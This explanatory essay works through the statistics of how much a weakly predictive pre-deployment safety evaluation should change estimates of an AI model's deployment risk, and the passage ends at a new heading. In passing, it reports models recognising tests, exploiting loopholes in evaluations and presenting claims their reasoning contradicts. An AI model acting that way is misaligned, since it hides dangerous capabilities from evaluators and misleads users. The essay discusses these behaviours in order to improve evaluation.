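# How much a weakly predictive pre-deployment evaluation should change an estimate of deployment risk

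## What can a test before release say about risk after release?

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's behaviour or abilities before the model is released to users or before its developer uses it internally. Large developers routinely run such tests and usually publish results alongside the model. A test set may hold a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, whereas at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

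Suppose a new model does better on a safety test than any of its predecessors, but the test is known to predict real behaviour poorly. The result should presumably still lower the estimate of the model's risk, but by less than the score suggests. Fairly elementary statistics can give the size of the reduction, provided it is clear what the test measured and what the score is meant to predict.

### The tests and the decisions they feed

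Most safety evaluations are fixed sets of prompts or tasks, the same for every model, with a rule for grading the responses. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI systems look for failures and adapt as the model responds. Business Standard lists role-playing, misleading instructions and repeated questioning among the usual methods. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice build a weapon, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Simulated use is the closest to real use. In a post on measuring alignment (whether models behave as intended), OpenAI describes taking de-identified conversations from real use and having different models continue them from the same point. Where the original conversation involved software tools, a separate language model makes up the tools' responses.

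OpenAI's reason for relying on such proxies is simply that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet.

Pre-release test results can affect which safeguards a developer applies. In the 2025 system card released with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that its testing had informed the decision to deploy the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than the Level 2 it chose for Claude Sonnet 4. Many developers have committed in advance to such decisions. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A key part of these frameworks is the if-then commitment, under which a developer adds security, access controls and monitoring if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with, say, a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out such help. The frameworks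 seldom set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so developers rely largely on judgement to estimate risk from test results.

Outsiders use the results too. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and METR will publish its own risk assessments. Customers can use the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which combines four public evaluations with a fifth that tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

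According to Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", and the claim is only as sound as those evals. Anthropic defines a safety eval more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. It distinguishes this from a measure of specific capabilities. The company says the results inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards go with it, and where to focus the next round of safety training.

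### What the score is a prediction of

"Safer" can refer to at least three different outcomes, and a score may predict one of them well and another hardly at all.

Behaviour on similar tests is the easiest to predict. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying factors (how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context) explained most of the differences between models. A good result on one benchmark is therefore a fair guide to results on others that draw on the same factor. Agreement between such benchmarks is not independent confirmation, however, because they can all miss the same problem.

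It is harder to predict how often the released model will do what the test was looking for, measured, for example, per 100,000 conversations. That rate depends on who the users are and on the product around the model. Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models through the interfaces for software developers, with some external safety filters relaxed. Anthropic warned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT, which can include instructions and filters that the developer interface lacks.

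Actual harm is even further removed from what a test measures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the safety-engineering standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A bad answer about pathogens harms someone only if a user acts on it, obtains the materials and gets past every other barrier. Two models with the same rate of bad answers can therefore carry very different risks.

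Information is lost at each step from test score to misbehaviour rate to harm. Suppose the correlation between test score and misbehaviour rate is 0.4, and the correlation between misbehaviour rate and harm is 0.5 (1 is a perfect relationship, 0 is none). If the test is related to harm only through the misbehaviour rate, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between test score and harm is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Evidence that a test predicts misbehaviour tolerably well is therefore not enough to show that it predicts harm.

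### Sampling noise and proxy error

A score can miss the outcome for two quite different reasons.

Sampling noise comes from having too few test prompts. If a model would fail on a proportion p of an endless supply of similar prompts, its measured failure rate on n of them will typically be off by about √(p(1−p)/n). For a true rate of 6% and 200 prompts, the typical error is 1.7 percentage points. If a second model has a true rate of 8%, and each model answers its own random 200 prompts, the worse model will have the lower measured failure rate roughly one time in five. With 5,000 prompts each, this would almost never happen.

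Proxy error is the error that remains even without sampling noise, because the test measures something other than the outcome. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology. Evidence that a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user work out why an experiment failed. The two skills may overlap, but the test covered only one of them. Batalis accepts that the evaluation may measure that skill well, and sees the problem in using the result to support a broader claim.

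Anthropic's guidance includes a worse case, in which a higher score can accompany worse behavior. As Ryan recounts in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that refuses every question about suicide could do very well on a test that counts refusals, yet fail to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. Adding another 10,000 questions would only make the measurement of refusals more precise. Single-question tests have a similar defect, because people often extract harmful material by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may comply by the fifth. According to Business Standard, Anthropic addresses this by having a second AI model play the user through a whole conversation and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

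Sampling noise is much easier to fix than proxy error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that for several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to recover the score on the full set. But any proxy error in the full set remains in the shorter test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, addresses the two problems in separate recommendations, advising benchmark designers to use statistical methods when comparing models and to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon".

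Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Tests can overstate or understate risk. Their results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks, and a capability test with that flaw would make a model look more dangerous than it is. But Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment, which is known as evaluation awareness, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI adds that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Because the error can go in either direction, subtracting a fixed safety margin from every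 score won't correct it.

According to Ryan, Anthropic's three priorities for developers are to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report statistical uncertainty. These practices reduce some proxy error and show how much sampling noise there is, but a developer could follow all three and still not know how closely its scores track behaviour after release. Finding that out requires comparing scores with outcomes across a number of models.

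### Five invented models

Here is such a comparison, with made-up figures. Both columns of data run the same way, so that higher is worse.

| Model | Failures on the test | Score, z | Misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations | Outcome, z | Product of the two z's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | −1.5 | 55 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| B | 9% | −0.5 | 35 | −1.5 | +0.75 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 11% | +0.5 | 45 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
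| E | 13% | +1.5 | 65 | +1.5 | +2.25 |
| Mean | 10% | 0 | 50 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 1 | 10 | 1 | |

The five models form the reference class, the set of comparable models that defines the average and the normal amount of variation. The standard deviation measures that variation and is the square root of the models' average squared difference from the mean. Dividing a model's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives its standardised score, or z. Model A, at 7%, is three points better than average, which is 1.5 standard deviations, so its z is −1.5. Standardising puts test failures and real-world misbehaviour on the same scale.

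The correlation, usually written ρ (rho), is the average of the last column, here 0.4. It is high when models that are bad on the test are also bad in use, and it falls whenever a model like A does well on the test but worse than average in practice. It measures the evaluation's predictive strength. Five models are far too few to establish it. Without model E, the correlation in this table would be about −0.37, and the test would seem worse than useless. The example assumes that a much larger set of models also gave 0.4.

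A score's z also depends on the reference class. A score that is unusual among one company's last five models may be ordinary among all the models on the market.

### Why taking the score at face value and ignoring it both fail

A sixth model, F, fails only 6% of the test, so its z is −2. Before the test, with no other information about F, the best estimate of its misbehaviour rate was its class average of 50 per 100,000. This estimate is the prior, and the estimate updated with the test result is the posterior.

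Taking the score at face value means assuming that F will be as far below average in use as it was on the test. That is two standard deviations, which puts the estimate at 30 per 100,000, 40% below average. Ignoring the score leaves the estimate at the average of 50 per 100,000.

Both policies can be compared on the five models whose outcomes are known. Taking the score at face value would have predicted 35 for model A, which turned out at 55, and would have missed B and D by 10 each, giving an average squared error of 120 over the five. Ignoring the test and predicting 50 every time would have done better, with an average squared error of 100. These figures are invented, but the problem is general. With both quantities in standard deviations, the average squared error is 2(1 − ρ) for face value and 1 for ignoring the score, so face value is worse whenever the correlation ρ is below 0.5.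 This happens because an exceptionally good score usually owes something to luck or to peculiarities of the test, neither of which carries over to deployment.

Even a weak test deserves some weight. A developer whose new model failed 20% of the test would surely be alarmed. If some results would raise the estimate of risk, others must lower it, because the estimate before the test is an average of the estimates that would follow each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. OpenAI also found some evidence from practice. In one study, models behaved differently in production than on comparable test cases, but those that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production.

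Adjusting the estimate only part of the way is more accurate than both policies. Multiplying each model's score z by the correlation before making the prediction lowers the average squared error to 84. That is a modest improvement on 100, and a test with a correlation of 0.4 can't provide a dramatic one. For model F, this gives a posterior of 42 per 100,000, which is 16% below the average.

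## How far should one score move the estimate?

Model F scored two standard deviations better than average, and its estimated misbehaviour rate fell by 0.8 of a standard deviation. The ratio between the two, 0.4, is the correlation between score and outcome. In general:

expected outcome z = ρ × score z

The estimate doesn't move if ρ is 0, and it moves as far as the score did if ρ is 1. There are two standard proofs that ρ is the best possible multiplier, which five invented models can't show. One method is to find the straight line that best predicts the outcomes of past models, and the other is to start from a prior and update it on a noisy reading.

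### The line that predicts best

Suppose a developer plots one point for each past model, with the score z along the bottom and the outcome z up the side. It wants to predict outcomes by multiplying every score by some fixed number b. For a model with score x and outcome y, the error is y − bx. The average squared error over all the models is

average of y² − 2b × (average of xy) + b² × (average of x²)

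In standard units, the averages of x² and y² are both 1, and the average of xy is the correlation ρ. The expression therefore equals 1 − 2bρ + b², or (b − ρ)² + (1 − ρ²). Only the first term depends on b, and it is smallest, at zero, when b = ρ.

Setting b to 1 takes the score at face value, and setting b to 0 ignores it. With ρ = 0.4, the best choice of b leaves an average squared error of 0.84. For the five invented models this error was 84, because their outcomes had a standard deviation of 10, which multiplies the squared error by 100.

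The best line is flatter than most people would draw by eye. The points usually form a tilted ellipse, and people tend to draw the line along its length, at 45 degrees, which is the face-value prediction. The online textbook Inferential Thinking finds the best line by cutting the plot into narrow vertical strips and averaging the heights of the points in each strip. The line through those averages has a slope equal to the correlation.

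This derivation shows that b = ρ gives the best straight line whatever the shape of the data. A curve might predict better than the line, but Kennaway (1998) proves in *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* that no curve can if scores and outcomes jointly follow a normal distribution, because the average outcome at every score then lies exactly on the line.

### The same answer from a prior

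The Bayesian derivation starts with a normal prior for the outcome, with mean μ and variance τ². Suppose the developer can convert the test result to the outcome's scale, giving a reading s that equals the true outcome plus an error. The error is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and is independent of the outcome. It includes both proxy error and sampling noise.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible outcome by the probability of getting the reading s if that outcome were the true one. Multiplying two normal curves gives another normal curve. Its centre is an average of μ and s, with weights proportional to 1/τ² and 1/σ², so whichever is more precise counts for more. Rearranging gives

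posterior mean = μ + w × (s − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the prior variance divided by the total variance of the readings. This is the share of the variation in readings that comes from real differences between models.

This looks different from ρ × z, but only because it is in raw units. The standard deviation of the readings is √(τ² + σ²). The covariance between reading and outcome is τ², since the error is unrelated to the outcome. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

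ρ = τ² / (τ × √(τ² + σ²)) = τ / √(τ² + σ²) = √w

A reading with standardised score z lies z × √(τ² + σ²) from the mean. Multiplying that distance by w, then dividing by τ to express the result in standard deviations of the outcome, gives z × τ / √(τ² + σ²). This equals ρ × z, so the two derivations agree.

Outcomes in Model F's reference class had a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000 conversations, and ρ was 0.4, so w is 0.4² = 0.16 and the readings have a standard deviation of 25. F's score of z = −2 then corresponds to a reading of 50 − 2 × 25 = 0, which, taken literally, means that F never misbehaves. Giving that reading 16% of the weight and the class average of 50 the other 84% produces an estimate of 42 per 100,000, as before.

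The Bayesian approach requires the further assumption that the prior and the error are both normal, but it gives a full distribution for the outcome as well as a best guess.

### What goes into the size of the shift

Developers usually publish scores as percentages, so it is useful to have the rule in the test's own units:

estimate = mean outcome + ρ × (outcome SD / score SD) × (score − mean score)

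The statistics course notes *Discussion 12* (2025) include the conversion from standard units to this form as an exercise. For model F, the formula gives 50 + 0.4 × (10/2) × (6 − 10) = 42. Each percentage point on the test changes the estimate by 2 misbehaviours per 100,000 conversations.

By the same formula, the shift equals ρ times the outcome's standard deviation times the score's z.

The correlation ρ is the strength of the signal. A developer can't read it off the new model's result, however impressive that is.

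The outcome's standard deviation measures how much models differ in use, so when it is small, a test score can't move the estimate far. If all the models in F's class had misbehaviour rates within a few points of 50, with a standard deviation of 2, the same score would move the estimate by only 1.6 points.

The score's z measures how surprising the result is. F was four points better than average, which is two standard deviations. In a class where failure rates had a standard deviation of eight points, the same four-point gap would be half a standard deviation, and the estimate would fall from 50 to 48.

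Doubling any of the three quantities doubles the shift. An announcement that a new model fails 6% of a safety test where its predecessor failed 10% includes only part of the information needed to calculate the third quantity, and none for the other two. To estimate how much safer the model is likely to be in use, a reader has to find the missing information elsewhere or guess.

### Correlation or its square?

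Two shrinkage factors have now appeared for the same test. The estimate moved 0.4 of the way in standard units, but the raw reading received a weight of 0.16. Both factors are correct, but people often confuse them.

Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results?* gives an example in which a government research programme runs randomised trials on 2,000 health interventions. True quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each trial adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The trials are unbiased, so repeated trials of an intervention with quality 0.7 would average 0.7. But an intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. Half the variance in the scores is noise, so w is 0.5, and luck probably contributed as much to the score of 4 as quality did.

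The same update looks milder in standard units, where the score is multiplied by 0.71 instead of halved. Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and a score of 4 is 2.83 standard deviations above average. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, so the expected quality of 2 is two standard deviations above average. The ratio 2/2.83 = 0.71 is the square root of 0.5 and also the correlation between score and quality.

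The contrast is greater for weaker tests. In another batch of Neyman's trials, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, so quality accounts for only 10% of the scores' variance of 10. A score of 10 then implies an expected quality of 1, which is better than about 84% of interventions. The trial is still informative despite this 90% discount, because the correlation between score and quality is 0.32 and the standardised score shrinks only from 3.2 to 1. One reader objected that discounts of this size depend on the noise being at least comparable to the spread in true quality. If the best intervention were ten standard deviations better than average, ordinary noise would hardly affect the estimate of its quality.

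Another reader used the essay to correct an older, much-cited one, *Why the tails come apart* (2014), which explains why the most extreme performers on a predictor are seldom the most extreme on the outcome. The older essay says that if a factor explains half the variance in an outcome, someone four standard deviations above average on the factor should be two above average on the outcome. But variance explained is ρ², and standardised scores shrink by ρ, which here is √0.5, or about 0.71. The expected outcome is therefore 2.83 standard deviations above average. The difference is substantial, since about one person in 40 is at least two standard deviations above average and only about one in 430 is at least 2.83 above. The older essay's main conclusion still holds, because 2.83 is well short of 4.

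The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In his blog post *The usefulness of correlations*, Kennaway originally had a student predict a quantity by multiplying a raw reading by the correlation, 0.6. He later marked this formula as wrong. The quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and the reading has one of about 1.67, so the right multiplier is 0.6 × 1/1.67 = 0.36.

For AI evaluations, ρ is usually the right multiplier, because test failures and misbehaviour in deployment have to be standardised before they can be compared. Using ρ² instead makes the shift too small by a factor of 1/ρ. The error is minor at ρ = 0.9, but at ρ = 0.3 a score one standard deviation from the mean would move the estimate by 0.09 standard deviations instead of 0.3.

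Squaring a correlation also makes weak evidence seem weaker than it is. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, illustrate this with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The total winnings correlate 0.45 with the nickel's result and 0.89 with the dime's. Squaring these correlations gives 20% and 80% of the variance, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much as the nickel. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, which matches the ratio of the unsquared correlations.

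### How much uncertainty is left

Variance explained does have a proper use, which is to work out how uncertain the estimate remains. The least-squares derivation left an average squared error of 1 − ρ² in standard units. Taking the square root and converting back to the outcome's units gives

remaining SD = outcome SD × √(1 − ρ²)

The Bayesian calculation gives the same figure. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal, the remaining uncertainty is the same whether the model did well or badly on the test.

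| Predictive strength, ρ | Shift in the estimate at z = −1 | Remaining SD (before the test = 1) | Variance explained, ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.995 | 1% |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.954 | 9% |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.866 | 25% |
| 0.7 | −0.70 | 0.714 | 49% |
| 0.9 | −0.90 | 0.436 | 81% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, a score one standard deviation better than average lowers the risk estimate by 0.3 standard deviations but reduces the spread around it by less than 5%. The shift in the estimate is proportional to ρ, whereas the fractional reduction in spread is roughly ρ²/2 for small ρ. A weak test can therefore justify a noticeably lower estimate of risk, but not much more confidence in it. Halving the spread takes a correlation of about 0.87.

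The test shifted the 95% range for model F from about 30 to 70 misbehaviours per 100,000 conversations to about 24 to 60. The class average of 50 is still well inside the range, and so is the face-value estimate of 30.

For comparison, Funder and Ozer cite a correlation of 0.44 between height and weight among American adults. They also cite a review of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology, which averaged 0.19, with only a quarter above 0.29. By that standard, an evaluation with ρ = 0.3 would be a fairly good predictor.

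### What a weak correlation says about a single model

Kennaway, a computer scientist, thinks correlations of this size are useless for reliable predictions about individual cases. He starts with the easiest prediction he can think of, whether the outcome will be above or below average. The best guess is that the outcome falls on the same side of average as the score. If the score and outcome are jointly normal with correlation ρ, this guess is right with probability arccos(−ρ)/π. That is 56% at ρ = 0.2, 67% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.8, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Being right 95% of the time requires a correlation of 0.988.

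For ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 60%. Kennaway shows that the same percentages apply to guessing that, of two randomly chosen individuals, the one with the higher score also has the higher outcome. A developer makes a similar guess when it calls a new model safer than an older one because the new model did better on a test. If ρ = 0.3 and the developer knows only which model did better, the claim would be wrong about four times in ten.

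Extreme scores are more reliable, but they are too rare to help much. At ρ = 0.5, fewer than five individuals in 1,000 score far enough from average for the guess about their outcome to be 95% reliable. At ρ = 0.3, a model would have to score about 5.2 standard deviations from average, and practically none would.

Kennaway would rather find something better to measure. His blog post compares a correlation of 0.6 with a crude measurement whose typical error is a tenth of the spread in the quantity being measured. The crude measurement has a correlation of 0.995 with the true value and puts a case on the correct side of the average about 97% of the time, compared with 70% for the correlation of 0.6. A commenter on the post pointed out that the link between smoking and lung cancer is worth knowing about even though it would make a poor diagnostic test. Kennaway answered that a correlation of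 0.6 doesn't become a good measurement just because nothing better is available. The reply was that a bad measurement can still be the best one available.

That is usually the position before a release, when the choice is between a weak predictor and none.

Funder and Ozer are much more positive about small correlations, although they don't really dispute the arithmetic. They present a correlation of 0.30 as 65 correct predictions and 35 wrong ones, which sounds better than 60%. But that presentation assumes two categories of equal size, such as treated and untreated patients. For continuous quantities split at the middle, one of their footnotes gives a closer approximation, which works out to 60 in 100, the same as Kennaway's figure.

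The disagreement is about when such odds are useful. In Funder and Ozer's examples, small effects add up. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.03, yet it corresponded to 85 fewer heart attacks in a sample of 10,845 people. A baseball player's skill has a correlation of 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, but over a season of about 550 turns it separates the best hitters from the worst. Kennaway grants that predictions like these do better than chance on average, and that this is enough for some purposes. A casino, for example, can profit without knowing who will win the next bet.

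A small change in the estimated misbehaviour rate can also mean a large change in expected harm if the model is widely used. Model F's estimate fell by 8 misbehaviours per 100,000 conversations, which means 8,000 fewer expected misbehaviours over 100 million conversations.

The comparison with aspirin fails in one respect. The luck of individual patients averages out over thousands of them, but ρ describes a relationship across models. If the test result is misleading for model F, the same error affects all 100 million conversations. That error would average out only over many releases, and a developer makes few. The expected reduction in harm is real, but nobody can count on getting it from any particular model.

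How far to act on such a shift therefore depends partly on how burdensome the action would be. A post on Econlib, an economics site, illustrates this with aspirin and chemotherapy, which had similarly small correlations with recovery in the review it discusses. Taking an aspirin a day is painless, so a small benefit justifies it, but chemotherapy is horrible and should have to offer a larger benefit.

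Kennaway also warns that a correlation across individuals doesn't show what would happen to one individual's outcome if its score changed. Outcomes can rise with scores across a population even if each individual's outcome falls or stays the same when its own score rises. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an average model for safety until its score improves from z = 0 to z = −1. The ρ × z rule doesn't imply that the model's misbehaviour will fall by 0.3 standard deviations, unless the models used to estimate ρ got their scores in much the same way.

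### A rate that varies by factors of ten

Model F's class was unusually simple. Real misbehaviour can be so rare, and its rate can differ so much between models, that it makes more sense to say one model misbehaves ten times as often as another than to say it has 10 more cases per 100,000. A normal distribution also fits such rates badly, because if the standard deviation is as large as the mean, it assigns substantial probability to rates below zero.

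The usual solution is to use the logarithm of the rate. In base 10, a rate of 1 per 100,000 becomes 0, a rate of 10 per 100,000 becomes 1 and a rate of 100 per 100,000 becomes 2. Each step up this scale multiplies the rate by ten, and negative rates can't occur.

Suppose that before any testing, the estimate of a new model's misbehaviour rate has a median of 10 per 100,000 turns, where a turn is a single response by the model. The prior on the base-10 log of this rate is normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The model then takes a safety evaluation with a predictive strength of ρ = 0.3 and scores one standard deviation better than average, so z = −1.

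The rule shifts the mean by 0.3 × (−1) × 1 = −0.3 on the log scale, giving a posterior mean of 0.7. The median falls to 10^0.7, or about 5 per 100,000 turns, so a moderately good score on a weak test has roughly halved the estimate.

Taking the score at face value would have cut the estimate tenfold, to 1 per 100,000. Using ρ² by mistake would have given about 8 per 100,000. The median would fall to 1 only if the model scored z = −3.3, which only about one model in 2,300 would achieve.

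The outcome's spread matters as much here as it did for model F. If misbehaviour rates had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale (a factor of about three), the same score on the same test would lower the median only to about 7.

The test halves the median but leaves a very wide range of plausible rates. Before the test, the 95% range extended 1.96 standard deviations either way, a factor of about 91 above or below the median, or from 0.11 to 912 per 100,000 turns. The test reduces the standard deviation to √(1 − 0.09) = 0.954 of its earlier value, which narrows the factor only to about 74 and gives a new range of about 0.07 to 371. The upper end is much lower, but a rate of 100 per 100,000, ten times the original median, is still quite possible.

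The developer could have worked out most of this before running the test. With ρ = 0.3, the possible posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, so there was a 95% chance that the result would put the median between 2.6 and 39 per 100,000. If the developer would make the same decision at both ends of that range, the evaluation is unlikely to change that decision.

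## How does a shift in standard deviations become a probability of harm?

A score one standard deviation better than average on a test with ρ = 0.3 lowers the estimated outcome by 0.3 standard deviations. That number alone isn't enough to act on, because it could mean 3% or 75% less misbehaviour, depending on how much comparable models differ in use.

### How much comparable models differ

Suppose models in a class behave so similarly in use that one standard deviation changes the misbehaviour rate by a factor of only 1.1. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations then divides the estimated rate by 1.1^0.3, or about 1.03. If one standard deviation is a factor of 100, the same shift divides the rate by 100^0.3, or about 4. In the uniform class, even a test with ρ = 0.9 would lower the estimate by only 8%. A developer can therefore learn more about risk from a weak test for misbehaviour whose rate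 varies widely between models than from a strong test for misbehaviour whose rate is nearly the same in all of them.

The spread between real models is large for some kinds of harmful output and small for others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, produced disallowed content in ChatGPT conversations. Per 100,000 responses, the rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 for extremist content, and 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7 for unsafe help with self-harm. On a log scale, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.2 for extremism and 1.2 for self-harm. A score of z = −1 on a test with ρ = 0.3 would therefore lower the estimated rate by about 35% for extremism and 5% for self-harm.

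Four releases from one company give only a rough estimate of the spread, and extremist content is so rare that some of the variation in its rate is probably sampling noise. This noise inflates the standard deviation, which makes the estimated shift too large if ρ comes from elsewhere, as it does here. If the developer instead estimates ρ from the same noisy rates, the noise lowers the correlation by the same factor as it inflates the standard deviation, and the two errors cancel.

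Williams and colleagues also compare rates mostly by their ratio, because they care less about absolute errors than about errors by a factor large enough to change the expected harm. The rates of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked in GPT-5.4 ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 responses (for remarking in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation) to 322 (for presenting something as true when its reasoning indicated otherwise). Five extra cases per 100,000 would double the rate for extremism but raise the rate for fabricated facts by less than 2%.

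A rate of zero can't be plotted on a log scale, so Williams and colleagues add half a case, which turns K cases in N responses into a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). No cases in 200,000 responses then becomes 0.25 per 100,000. Another common convention, (K + 1)/(N + 2), would give 0.5 per 100,000. For the rarest misbehaviours, this fairly arbitrary choice can change the estimate by a factor of two, as much as a moderately good score did in the earlier example.

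### Why the mean falls further than the median

Incidents add up in ordinary units, so a developer who wants to know how many to expect has to convert back from logarithms. After that conversion, the median and the mean are no longer equal.

In the earlier example, the misbehaviour rate had a median of 10 per 100,000 responses, and one standard deviation was a factor of ten, or σ = 2.30 in natural logarithms. The mean of a log-normal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), which is about 14 here, so the mean rate is 142 per 100,000. Over 100 million responses, the expected number of misbehaviours is 142,000, even though there is a 50% chance of fewer than 10,000.

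The gap comes from the small chance that the model is very bad. Only 2.3% of the prior probability lies above 1,000 per 100,000, but those rates contribute 62% of the mean.

A test score multiplies the median by exp(ρσz). It also reduces the variance of the log rate from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², which lowers the mean further:

new mean / old mean = exp(ρσz − ρ²σ²/2)

For z = −1 and ρ = 0.3, the median falls to 0.50 of its prior value and the mean to 0.39.

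| Score, z | Median per 100,000 | Mean per 100,000 | Mean relative to prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 | 142 | 1 |
| −2 | 2.5 | 28 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 5 | 56 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 10 | 112 | 0.79 |
| +1 | 20 | 223 | 1.57 |
| +2 | 40 | 444 | 3.14 |

In the z = 0 row, an exactly average score leaves the median at 10 but cuts the mean by 21%. The score makes both very high and very low rates less plausible, and the high rates affect the mean far more, so the mean falls. For example, if new evidence narrows two equally likely rates from 1 and 100 to 2 and 50, the midpoint on the log scale stays at 10. The mean drops from 50.5 to 26, because the high rate falls by 50 while the low rate rises by only 1.

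Before the test, the developer must expect its estimate of the mean to stay the same on average, because increases from bad scores offset the reductions from good ones. A score of z = ρσ/2, or about +0.35, leaves the mean unchanged. Roughly 64% of possible results fall below that score and lower the mean, while the other 36% raise it, sometimes severalfold.

The mean is the right quantity for expected harm, but it depends heavily on the distribution's upper tail, which the developer knows least about. Suppose the developer could be sure that no model in the class misbehaves more than 1,000 times per 100,000 responses. The median would hardly change, but the prior mean would drop from 142 to 55. A score of z = −1 would then lower the mean to 33, a reduction of 40%, compared with 61% without the cap. The 61% reduction in expected harm therefore depends partly on assumptions about extremely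 bad models that nobody may ever have observed.

### Harm that starts at a threshold

Some risks arise only when a model passes a threshold, so a rate is the wrong way to describe them. For example, a model might be useless to someone building a weapon until it is good enough to get them past the hardest step. One way to represent this is to give each model a hidden severity, normally distributed across the reference class, and assume that harm occurs if the severity exceeds a threshold t.

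A standard result about normal distributions, which appears in general form in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gives the probability of harm after a test. If score and severity are standardised and jointly normal, then severity among models with score z is also normal, with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The probability that it exceeds the limit is

P(harm) = Φ((ρz − t) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x.

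If the prior probability of harm is 1%, the limit is t = 2.33, because a normal quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. With ρ = 0.3 and z = −1, the expression in brackets is (−0.3 − 2.33)/0.954 = −2.75, so the probability of harm falls to 0.30%. The table also includes a prior of 10% (t = 1.28).

| Score, z | Probability of harm, prior 1% | Probability of harm, prior 10% |
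|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.11% | 2.4% |
| −1 | 0.30% | 4.9% |
| 0 | 0.74% | 9.0% |
| +1 | 1.7% | 15% |
| +2 | 3.5% | 24% |

These are large changes for a weak test. Between the best and worst scores in the table, a 1% risk varies by a factor of about 30. (A test that reports only a pass or a fail needs a different calculation, based on how often dangerous and harmless models pass.)

The rarer the harm, the larger the proportional reduction. A score of z = −1 cuts a 10% risk roughly in half, a 1% risk by 70%, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 by 87%. This pattern should make a reader suspicious, because it means a mediocre test is most reassuring about the harms developers have the least experience with. It occurs because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast that moving the distribution's centre slightly further from a distant limit removes most of the probability beyond that limit.

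A score is less reassuring when the distribution has heavier tails. Student's t distribution resembles a normal distribution but gives extreme values more probability. *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution* (2016) gives the formula for repeating the calculation. If score and severity jointly follow a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, then severity given a score x also follows a t distribution, with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. Its centre is still ρx, but its squared scale is (1 − ρ²) × (ν + x²)/(ν + 1), which grows as the score becomes more extreme in either direction.

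With four degrees of freedom, one standard deviation is √2 times the scale in which the formula measures x, so z = −1 becomes x = −1.41. A 1% prior puts the limit at 3.75. For the same prior, correlation and score, the probability of harm after the test is 0.52%, compared with 0.30% under the normal distribution.

At z = −2, the probability of harm rises to 1.3%, above the 1% prior, even though the score was excellent. In this distribution, a model that is an outlier on the test is more likely to be an outlier in other ways too, and that outweighs the excellent score. Finding out whether AI models behave like this would take a very large set of past models, because only one in a hundred crosses the limit.

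This effect depends on how score and severity are related at the extremes, which a correlation computed mostly from ordinary models does not determine. Heavy tails in severity alone would not produce it. If severity were log-normal and its logarithm were jointly normal with the score, the developer could take logs of both severity and the limit and get exactly the probabilities in the table.

### Why correlations multiply along a chain

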